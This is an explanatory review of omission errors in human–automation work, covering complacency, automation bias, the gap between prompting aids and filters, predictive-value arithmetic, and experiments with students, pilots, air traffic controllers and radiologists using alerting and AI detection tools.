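# Errors of omission when automation decides what reaches the human operator

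## What an omission error is, and two ways automation can cause one

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, an omission error is a failure to act on a problem because an automated system did not signal it. Pilots, plant operators, radiologists and content moderators work with alarms, detectors or software that sorts cases by risk. These systems catch many problems that people would overlook, but when they miss one, the person working with them often misses it too.

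*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory task that shows the error in a simple form. A student uses a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target on a screen. The screen also shows a map and four gauges, each with a red zone at the top and bottom. When a gauge enters the red, the student has to press a button. Usually a monitoring aid displays a message about the event and recommends what to do. Then one gauge enters the red and no message appears. The gauge is in plain view, and the student knows that the gauges are always accurate and that the aid is not. The reading returns to normal after ten seconds, and a student who has not pressed the button by then because no message appeared has made an omission error.

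In the opposite case, a commission error, a person acts on a wrong signal or recommendation. In the same task, the aid sometimes displays an instruction that the gauges contradict, and a student who follows it makes a commission error.

A missed gauge counts as an omission error only if the automation caused the miss. People also overlook gauges when they have no aid, so the person must have been likely to catch it unaided. To account for this, Skitka gave some students the same events without the aid. An accident investigator has no such comparison group and has to infer what the crew would have noticed without the automation.

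### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers explain these errors with two overlapping terms. One is automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for omission and commission errors that come from treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a mental shortcut that replaces one's own search and checking. Some later definitions fit omission errors less well. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe the bias as favoring automated recommendations over one's own judgment, but in an omission error the automation may have made no recommendation.

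Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. By this definition, an operator can make an omission error without being complacent. If an aid fails very rarely and an operator with other work to do checks the gauges at a sensible rate, the operator will still miss some failures that occur between checks.

Researchers often use "complacency" and "automation bias" more loosely than this. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it. They also report psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the term implies operators are at fault when the problem is often the tool's design. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping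 phenomena, both centered on attention. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably.

Distinguishing the two causes is still useful because they can call for different remedies. A student who hardly ever glances at the gauges may be complacent. Another student checks them often enough and sees a reading at the edge of the red, but does nothing because he takes the lack of a message from the aid to mean that nothing is wrong.

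### What a silence is worth

Most detectors give each case a score and flag the cases that score above a threshold. A miss is a real problem that the detector does not flag. A false alarm is a flag on a case with no problem. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real problems that the detector flags, and prevalence is the share of all cases that are real problems.

Suppose software scores 10,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and 100 of the women have cancer, a prevalence of 1%. The two columns show invented results for the same software at two thresholds.

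| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Images without a flag | 9,722 | 8,915 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 9% |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.79% | 99.94% |

Lowering the threshold prevents 15 misses but adds 792 false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) note in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the system's designer typically chooses the threshold, which the operator then has to work with.

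The last row of the table shows why operators have trouble noticing misses. At the higher threshold, the software misses one cancer in five, yet 99.79% of the women it doesn't flag are cancer-free. The same 20 women account for both the missed cancers and the remaining 0.21%. Because cancer is rare here, 99% of unflagged women would be cancer-free even if the software never flagged anyone. An operator therefore can't learn much about a detector's sensitivity from a long run of cases it correctly left unflagged.

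Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the positive predictive value, and the share of silences that are right the negative predictive value. With prevalence $p$, sensitivity $s$ and a false alarm rate $f$ (the share of problem-free cases that the detector flags), Bayes' theorem gives the negative predictive value:

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-s)\,p}$$

The software's silence can be much less reliable in a population where cancer is more common. At the higher threshold, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.02. If prevalence rises from 1% to 10% and the software stays the same, the negative predictive value falls from 99.79% to about 97.8%. One in 45 cases that the software doesn't flag is then a cancer, compared with one in 486 before.

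### Reliance and compliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer named two ways people respond to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting because the automation has signalled, and reliance is not acting because it is silent. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit warning for carburetor ice, which can cause engine failure. A pilot who acts against the ice when the warning comes on is complying, and one who does nothing about ice as long as the warning stays off is relying on it.

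Here too, according to Alberdi and colleagues, the operator's inaction must result from the absence of a warning, not merely coincide with it. A pilot who has personally checked for ice and found none is not relying on the warning system, although an observer would see the same inaction.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler argue in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that how far an operator complies should depend only on how often the flags are right, and how far the operator relies should depend only on how often the silences are right. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. In the mammogram example, a radiologist has good reason to doubt any single flag, since most are false, and good reason to believe any single silence. Even so, a radiologist who relies on silence alone will miss 20 cancers.

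### Prompting aids and filters

All of this assumes that the person could have checked the information directly. In the gauge task, the gauges stayed on the screen. Alberdi and colleagues make the same assumption in their general account of alerting tools, where the user sees the raw data, such as a patient's pulse, the positions of two vehicles or the text of a document, and the tool adds marks that point to things worth considering. They describe an omission error as a failure to act "despite non-automated indications of problems".

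A prompting aid is automation that marks some cases while the person can still see all of them. For example, the mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues studied marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist can still read the whole image.

If the software, scores and threshold stay the same but images that score below the threshold no longer go to a radiologist, the software becomes a filter. A filter is automation that withholds some cases so that the person sees only the rest. The withheld images are the filter's cleared cases.

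At the higher threshold, 20 women with cancer have unflagged images. With the prompting aid, a radiologist still reads those images and may find some of the cancers. How many depends on how hard the radiologist searches unflagged images. With the filter, the radiologist never sees those images, so finds none of the cancers, however careful they are. The system as a whole therefore misses at least 20 cancers, and whoever set the threshold fixed that minimum before the reading began.

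A reader who distrusts a prompting aid can search the unmarked images harder, so each reader repeatedly chooses whether to rely on the aid. With a filter, whoever sets the threshold makes that choice once for every reader and every cleared case, so telling readers to be more vigilant cannot undo it.

With a filter, readers also lose a source of evidence about how reliable the automation is. A radiologist who catches a cancer that a prompting aid left unmarked learns something about how often the aid misses cancers. Users of a filter see its false alarms but never see its misses, so they can't learn from experience how often it is right when it withholds a case, which is what their reliance on it should depend on.

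A filter may still be the better design in some settings. A person who has to read 10,000 images will be tired or hurried for many of them, and might find only a few of the 20 cancers. The filter leaves only 278 images to read, and the person may read those better with the time saved. Whether the filter is better overall depends on how many of the detector's misses a human reader would have caught, which has to be measured.

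An omission error caused by a filter fits the definition, since a person fails to act because the automation did not signal. But the person never had anything to check, so they have not lapsed in any ordinary sense, and "complacency" does not describe them.

### Cases in between

Many systems work as a prompting aid under some conditions and as a filter under others. For example, software may sort a queue of reports by risk, with the highest scores first. If the reviewer eventually reads every report, the sorting only changes the order of work. But suppose 400 reports arrive and the reviewer can read 250 in a shift. If the next day's high scores go in ahead of the leftovers, nobody ever reads the bottom of the list. The score of the 250th report then acts as a threshold, although nobody chose it and it doesn't appear in the software's settings. It also changes with the workload, so on a day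 with 800 reports the same reviewer stops at a higher score.

A summary works in a similar way. It can be a prompting aid for a reader who also opens the full document and can catch whatever the summary left out. For a colleague who never opens the document, even if it is one click away, the same summary is a filter that withholds everything it doesn't contain.

Alarm suppression keeps an alarm off the operator's screen even when the condition that triggers it is present. The screen may still show the underlying temperatures and pressures, so the operator could in principle find the problem, but would have to pick out the right reading among a great many with nothing to prompt the search.

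A system's classification therefore depends on how often anyone looks at the unflagged material while they can still act on it. If no one ever does, the system is a filter, even if its designers provided a button that shows everything.

### Where the ideas come from

The worry about complacency came from aviation. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum, Wiener and Curry (1980) quote an airline training manager who saw that automation had "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" among otherwise good first officers. They asked under what conditions operators start to use a warning system as their main way of noticing trouble, when its designers meant it as a backup.

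Wiener and Curry also expected warnings to be filtered. Warnings had multiplied so much that many in the industry thought pilots could not absorb them. Wiener and Curry gave counts of 188 warnings and caution alerts for the Boeing 707 and 455 for the 747. A consensus was forming around "smart" systems that would prevent obvious false alarms and rank the remaining warnings. Wiener and Curry asked whether the logic would become too complex for crews to check, whether its priorities would always be appropriate, and whether crews would recognize when they were not.

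Three years later, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic statement of the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator to monitor the automation. But people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm system has to do the monitoring. Someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge did not think more alarms would solve this, because too many flashing red lights confuse the operator.

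*Ironies of Automation* also describes a way of losing information that involves no alarm. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. The readings then stay normal until the fault is beyond control, so the operator can check every gauge and see nothing wrong. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

The phrase "automation bias" dates from the 1990s. Alberdi and colleagues credit it to Mosier and co-workers, who were studying pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka's group then extended the work to students. In these studies, participants could see the other instruments and were free to check them. The results therefore apply directly to prompting aids, but they don't answer Wiener and Curry's earlier question about alarms that a crew never receives.

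## What happens to human monitoring when the automation stays silent

Since the late 1980s, researchers have run experiments in which an automated aid misses some problems that participants could still find themselves. In most of these experiments, people with the aid caught fewer of the problems it missed than people working without it. The size of the effect varies a great deal, and one early experiment found almost no effect.

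### Experiments with students and other volunteers

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first measurements of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

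Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Both groups had the same three tasks, so workload alone can't explain the difference. Workload still mattered, since people caught nearly every failure when they had only the monitoring to do, whether or not the reliability varied.

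In Skitka's gauge experiment, half of the 80 students had a monitoring aid and half had none. All of them faced the same 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red or the aircraft symbol passing a marker on the map. The aid did not announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On average, the aided students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

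The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, the figure in the published paper. The 65% may come from a mix-up with commission errors, since these students also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, which is 65%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives 65% as the rate of following wrong instructions and 41% as the rate of missing silent events.

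The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Skitka's averages make it possible to break down this difference of five events:

- On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, it added about 11 correct responses.
- On the six events that it did not announce, it cost a little over two.
- On the six events where it gave a wrong instruction, it cost about four.

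Each silence therefore reduced the expected number of correct responses by about 0.38, and each correct prompt increased it by about 0.13. Leaving wrong instructions aside, an aid like this one would increase total correct responses as long as it announced at least three events for every one it missed. But this calculation treats all events as equally important and assumes that students would check the gauges just as often if the aid were more or less reliable. If the events an aid misses are the dangerous ones, it could do more harm than good even if it announced many more than three events for every one it missed.

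An earlier experiment found that an automated aid did almost no harm to monitoring. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that alerted them to such pairs. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

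The 20 aided students had a total of 40 chances to catch a pair that the aid had missed, and they caught 35. The unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. At the first failure, aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds and unaided students took 14.1. By the second failure, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had instead expected students to depend on the aid more as the session went on.

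This result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. The students only had to watch the screen and respond to what they saw, and Parasuraman and colleagues also found very good detection when monitoring was the only task. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that motivation helped too, because they had told the aided students that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. The students also had longer to respond. A pair stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, so a student who took 28 seconds still caught it, whereas the same delay would have counted as a miss under the ten-second limit in Skitka's gauge task. With only 40 chances in each group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate difference.

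Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, also simulated air traffic control, with 192 participants and a single automation failure for each. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft in conflict or close to it and left the participant to resolve the conflict, and another resolved conflicts by itself. The miss rate was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the conflict-resolving automation failed. Among participants who had both kinds, and for whom both failed, it was 15 points higher.

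Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlights to tell them where to look. None of the four groups worked without automation, so the experiment can't show how many of these conflicts people would have missed on their own. The results are still evidence against the idea that an aid is safe if it only points things out and leaves the decisions to people.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

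An aid can also fail by giving wrong advice, and in experiments this usually harms performance more than giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures in a simulated industrial process. Participants diagnosed problems with an aid that was right for several consecutive trials. Then, without warning, the advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. A control group never had an aid. Missing advice mainly made people slower and had a modest effect on accuracy, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

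Other results are similar. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed 41% of the unannounced events. In simulated airline flights described in Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Wrong advice can mislead experts as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

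These comparisons may make silence look safer than it is. People diagnosing a fault already know it exists, so they can tell that the advice is missing. An operator whose alarm fails to sound may have no reason to look for a problem. The task used by Wickens and colleagues is therefore better evidence about losing help with a known problem than about never being alerted to one.

### Pilots, controllers and radiologists

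Professionals also make omission errors, even though they have more training and more at stake than students. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerized displays complete simulated flights in which the automation failed to signal some events. The pilots made omission errors on 55% of the opportunities.

The pilots' 55% is higher than the 41% among Skitka's students, but the events were different. There was also no comparison group of pilots without the automation, so some of the 55% may be ordinary oversights. Aviation Today calls Skitka's later experiment the first to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

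In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulation was of a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. Skitka's experiment showed the same pattern.

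The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from breast screening. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) starts with data from a British clinical trial of a prompting aid. In the trial, 50 readers (radiologists and other trained staff) judged 180 cases both with and without the aid, which made no significant difference to their average performance. But the aid missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers dealt with its misses.

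Alberdi and colleagues therefore chose 60 new cases, 30 with cancer, so that the aid had failed on 20 of the cancers. In 11 of these it had marked only the wrong places, and in nine it had marked nothing. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the cases with the aid and did surprisingly badly. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without the aid. The table shows the share of correct decisions on whether to recall the woman for further tests.

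| Type of case | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The cases were difficult, since even the unaided readers recalled fewer than half of the unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. When Alberdi and colleagues left those out, aided readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers 54%.

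In the table, the unaided readers recalled more women in every category, including women without cancer. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The unaided readers may have been more willing to recall women, which would explain part of the gap. But the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and at most 13 for any other category, so the missing marks probably contributed too.

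Trusting the aid's silence also had a benefit. Aided readers made fewer unnecessary recalls among unmarked women without cancer, and the difference was statistically significant.

### False all-clears from AI

The mammography aid left some images unmarked, but an AI tool can also label an image normal. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how radiologists respond when such a label is wrong. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they had no AI. In the other three they saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had made up. Four of the 45 cancers came with the label "Normal", which the experimenter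 also read aloud.

Without AI, the radiologists missed these four cancers in an estimated 2.7% of readings. With the false label, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The same radiologists read the same images each time, so the increase can't be due to a difference between groups, although such a difference might explain the increase in the mammography study.

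However, Bernstein and colleagues analyzed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who did not fully believe the cover story. Five radiologists and four cancers give 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest miss rate runs from about 22% to 47%. The session without AI also always came first, so session order may have affected the results.

*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) tested a real AI model, SEE-AI, on images of the bowel taken by a tiny camera that the patient swallows. The model draws boxes around possible lesions. Of 1,550 lesions, readers missed 13.6% without the AI and 1.2% with it.

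But the readers who used the AI found no lesions that it had not flagged. Although they could in principle see the unflagged images, they found no more lesions than if the AI had withheld those images. This is weak evidence about how carefully they looked, because at most 18 of the known lesions were unflagged. It does mean that the AI's sensitivity limited how many lesions the readers and the AI found together.

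Radiologists sometimes overrule an AI that fails to flag a fracture. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. The researchers counted the occasions on which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. On 52 of them, the AI had missed a fracture and the radiologists were right. The count doesn't show how often a false all-clear persuades radiologists, because it leaves out every occasion when most of them went along with the AI's miss.

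In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. This may offer little reassurance about missed cancers, because the wrong opinions also included false alarms, and the AI produced more of those than the human first readers did. The second readers may have been good at dismissing false alarms without being any better at finding cancers that the AI had missed.

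### From the laboratory to rare failures

Experimenters make their aids fail often so that they have enough failures to study. Skitka's aid missed six events in 100, the sham AI missed four cancers in 45, and the mammography aid missed 20 cancers in 30. In many workplaces an operator may go months without a comparable failure. Thackray and Touchstone warned that they could not tell from their result what would happen with future air traffic systems that hardly ever fail. They suggested long field studies in which researchers insert occasional failures into real or highly realistic work.

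Frequent failures could make participants more alert, and laboratory miss rates therefore too low, but only if participants notice the failures. Ten of the readers who had used the mammography aid answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found its prompts more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Nobody had told the readers which cases were cancers, so they had little chance of learning that the aid had become less sensitive.

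Some experiments come closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once per person, so that no earlier failure can put the participant on guard. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), as Bowden and colleagues did later. But each person provides only one yes-or-no result, so the experiment needs many participants. The failure also still comes within a short session rather than after years of reliable service.

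Problems are also much more common in experiments than at work. Half of the patients in the chest X-ray and mammography experiments had cancer, whereas very few women in ordinary breast screening do. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality when they read a list with an unusually high share of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy on test sets correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. This mismatch affects the miss rates more than it affects the difference between aided and unaided readers, since both groups see the same cases.

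Even that difference depends on what the automation misses. In Skitka's task, the events the aid failed to announce were easy to see, and students without the aid missed almost none of them. Cancers that software misses may be hard for people to see too. If so, people would miss some of them even without the software, and its silence would cause fewer additional misses.

Suppose an aid misses ten out of every 1,000 real problems. At the rates in Skitka's experiment, people would miss about four of those ten with the aid and almost none without it. At the rates for unmarked cancers in the mammography experiment, they would miss about eight with the aid and five without. At Thackray and Touchstone's rates, they would miss about one either way. The experiments show that an aid's silence can cause people to miss problems, but not which of these cases a given workplace resembles. If the aid were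 a filter that withheld the ten problems, people would miss all ten, whichever experiment's rates applied.

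## Why people miss what the automation misses

Researchers know more about when people miss an aid's failures than about why. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates complacency on a computer, describes the conditions that produce it as well understood but the psychological theory as weak. The main possible explanations are that people move their attention to other tasks, trust the aid too much, hand responsibility over to it, or sensibly decide to check it less. More than one of these can apply to the same person.

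### Attention to other tasks

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model of where people look. A person is more likely to look at part of a display if it is conspicuous (salience), if something often happens there (expectancy) and if the task it serves is important (value). Having to move the eyes a long way makes a look less likely (effort):

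$$P(\text{look}) = \text{salience} - \text{effort} + \text{expectancy} + \text{value}$$

An aid that announces most events lowers expectancy, because the person rarely finds anything on the gauges that the aid has not already announced.

Wickens and co-workers tested the model with a simulated robotic arm. Participants practiced for hours, then completed six trials in which the automation worked. On the seventh, the automation received the wrong coordinates and guided the arm toward a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People whose autopilot moved the arm handled the failure worse than people who steered it themselves along a guidance line. According to Wickens, the model accurately predicted how much of the harm came from failing to monitor.

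Eye movements give more direct evidence. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, when the aid failed to detect a conflict, the air traffic controllers who also missed it looked at the radar less than those who caught it. Looking less may have caused the misses. But a controller who already suspects a conflict will look at the radar more, so noticing the conflict could partly explain the difference.

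In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues tested whether people miss malfunctions only because they aren't looking at the gauges. They superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking task, where people were already looking. People still detected fewer malfunctions than when they monitored the gauges without automation, so failing to look does not fully explain the misses.

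Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported signs of the same problem in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could record what each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Some people accepted a wrong diagnosis without checking enough readings. Others seem to have looked at the contradictory readings and either discounted them or failed to take them in. These were commission errors, but looking at a reading without taking it in could also explain the omission errors in the experiment by Duley and colleagues.

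Skitka's students who had the aid showed no statistically significant advantage at tracking over those without it, and they rated the work as equally difficult. If they had shifted their attention from the gauges to tracking, they should have tracked better. They may have used that attention to read the aid's messages, or been less attentive overall.

Romeo and Conti report that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, and that it is more likely when the automation's output is hard to verify. Parasuraman and colleagues found almost no misses when monitoring was the only task, but their participants could check the automation by looking at a gauge, which can take much less thought than checking a diagnosis.

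### Trust

Another common explanation is that people overestimate the aid and so stop checking it. Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated trust in a tool was a good predictor of how often they used it. But someone can use a tool often and still check it. The evidence that trust leads to poor monitoring is weaker, though Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people with more trust in an automated system monitored it less effectively.

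The students in Skitka's study made omission errors even though, on average, they underestimated how often the aid announced events. Everyone who had the aid remembered that the gauges were always accurate, and only three of the 40 described the aid as completely reliable.

Trust might still explain why some students made more errors than others. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer omission errors. Omission errors correlated at −0.32 with students' estimates of how many events the aid missed and at −0.35 with their estimates of how often it gave a wrong instruction, but only the second correlation was statistically significant. (The text of Skitka's report reverses the direction of this relationship, apparently because it treats a high estimate of failures as high perceived reliability.) Even the significant correlation may not show an effect of trust, because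 the students gave their estimates after the task. A student who caught an unannounced event learned that the aid had missed it, so catching more events could have lowered students' opinion of the aid.

### Handing over responsibility

People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An operator may treat an automated aid as another member of the group and leave part of the job to it.

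People don't have to trust the aid much to miss what it misses. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that knowing the aid is there may be enough, just as people can leave work to a colleague they don't think is especially good.

Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map task. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more omission errors, with a correlation of 0.44. This correlation was stronger than the one with perceived reliability, but the students again answered afterwards, when some may have been explaining errors they knew they had made. A student who had decided to spend more time on tracking might also have agreed with the statement.

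### Is it a mistake to check less?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that much so-called complacency is sensible behavior. An operator with several things to watch should rarely check one that rarely goes wrong, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that the operator checked less often. Without that comparison, Moray and Inagaki object in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, calling operators complacent just blames them.

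A simple model shows how the best checking rate depends on the aid. Suppose each check costs $c$ in attention taken from other work, problems that the aid misses arise $\lambda$ times an hour, and each costs $h$ for every hour that it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every $\tau$ hours, a problem goes unnoticed for $\tau/2$ hours on average. The total cost per hour is

$$C(\tau) = \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda h \tau}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}.$$

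If a better aid makes unannounced problems 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Each problem then goes unnoticed for ten times as long, but there are so few that the total time with an unnoticed problem falls by 90%. Someone investigating one of these problems would find that the operator took far longer to respond than before, even while following the best schedule.

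*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* derives such a benchmark for a flight simulation with several tasks. In this model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This can happen when each problem can be caught only for a fixed time, such as ten seconds. A check then has the same chance of finding a problem whether the previous check was 20 seconds or an hour ago, so the operator should either check every ten seconds or not at all. A change in reliability matters only if it makes checking no longer worthwhile.

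When the model's developers applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently. But their checking improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse, so these people may still have been learning how to divide their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of the criticism. Their definition of complacency includes monitoring below some standard or optimal rate, and they agree that it may be rational to favor manual tasks when an aid is very reliable. They reply that this strategy still worsens performance when the aid fails, and that experimenters can set a standard for checking in advance.

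Bahner, Manzey and colleagues compared participants' checking with a standard in experiments like the life-support task. The standard was to check every reading needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, depending on the experiment. Most of those participants had not checked enough readings, and few people who had checked all the necessary readings made the error.

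This answers the charge of circular reasoning, because the researchers can identify incomplete checking whether or not it leads to an error. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the most thorough strategy, checking every reading every time, isn't necessarily the best. If the aid is nearly always right and other work is waiting, an operator may do better to skip some checks.

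But people don't always economize rationally. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites evidence that people may keep relying on diagnostic aids that are less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore them.

### How a person who distrusts the aid can still miss more

Alberdi and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a causal graph of how features of the tool, the user and the case can lead to omission errors. Their main example is the mammography software. They propose three changes in behavior that could directly cause a miss, none of which requires the person reading the mammogram to trust the software.

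**Reduced search.** The reader doesn't look carefully at the whole image. This may be because most areas the software left unmarked have turned out to be healthy, so searching them less is a reasonable response to experience. But a reader who thinks the software is poor may also search less. Radiologists tend to want to explain each mark, so dismissing many false marks leaves them less time and concentration for the rest of the image. Making the software more sensitive usually adds false marks, so it can reduce search further.

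**Using the marks as a diagnosis.** The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to an area. A reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the marks was not supposed to reverse that decision because the software had marked nothing. A reader who does so treats the lack of a mark as evidence that the woman is healthy. When an image is very hard to judge and people have no better information, they may rely on a tool they consider unreliable. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect.

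With a raised threshold, the reader sees the suspicious feature but wants stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose images the software left unmarked. This can happen even if the reader thinks most of the marks are worthless. Suppose a clinic can recall 50 women in every 1,000, and the software's marks persuade a reader to recall ten women she would otherwise have passed. To stay within the limit, she has to pass ten she would have recalled. If the added ten include three cancers and the dropped ten include one, she finds two more cancers overall but misses one that she would have found without the software.

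In the mammography experiment, readers with the software recalled fewer women than readers without it, even among women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. This one result fits a raised threshold, since reduced search is unlikely to explain missing a cancer that was already marked. Readers might also dismiss a true mark when the marks around it are obviously false. But the aided readers may have been stricter to begin with.

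Alberdi and colleagues present the graph as incomplete. It doesn't show how much each cause contributes, which will vary between tools, users and cases.

### False alarms and misses by the aid

In theory, an aid's false alarms should also make people less likely to act on its warnings (compliance), and its misses should make them less likely to assume all is well when it gives no warning (reliance).

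Wickens and Colcombe tested this in experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots had to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. In one experiment, the basic on-off alert missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In another, with a lower threshold, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms.

The average tracking error was about 11% smaller with the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to greater reliance on the alert, since pilots could concentrate on tracking while it was silent. Pilots were also much better at telling conflicts from other traffic, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain.

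A more direct measure of reliance is how long pilots took to respond to conflicts the alert had missed, with a slower response indicating greater reliance. The paper is inconsistent on this measure. The results section reports greater reliance on the on-off alert at the lower threshold, but the discussion reports less.

The additional false alarms did little harm. They slowed responses by about a second when tracking was easy, but not on average across all conditions. Compliance with the on-off alert rose. But about 70% of the alerts in that experiment were correct, so pilots had good reason to act on them. Wickens and Colcombe warn that false alarms could do more harm where conflicts are rare, because well under half of alerts may be correct there.

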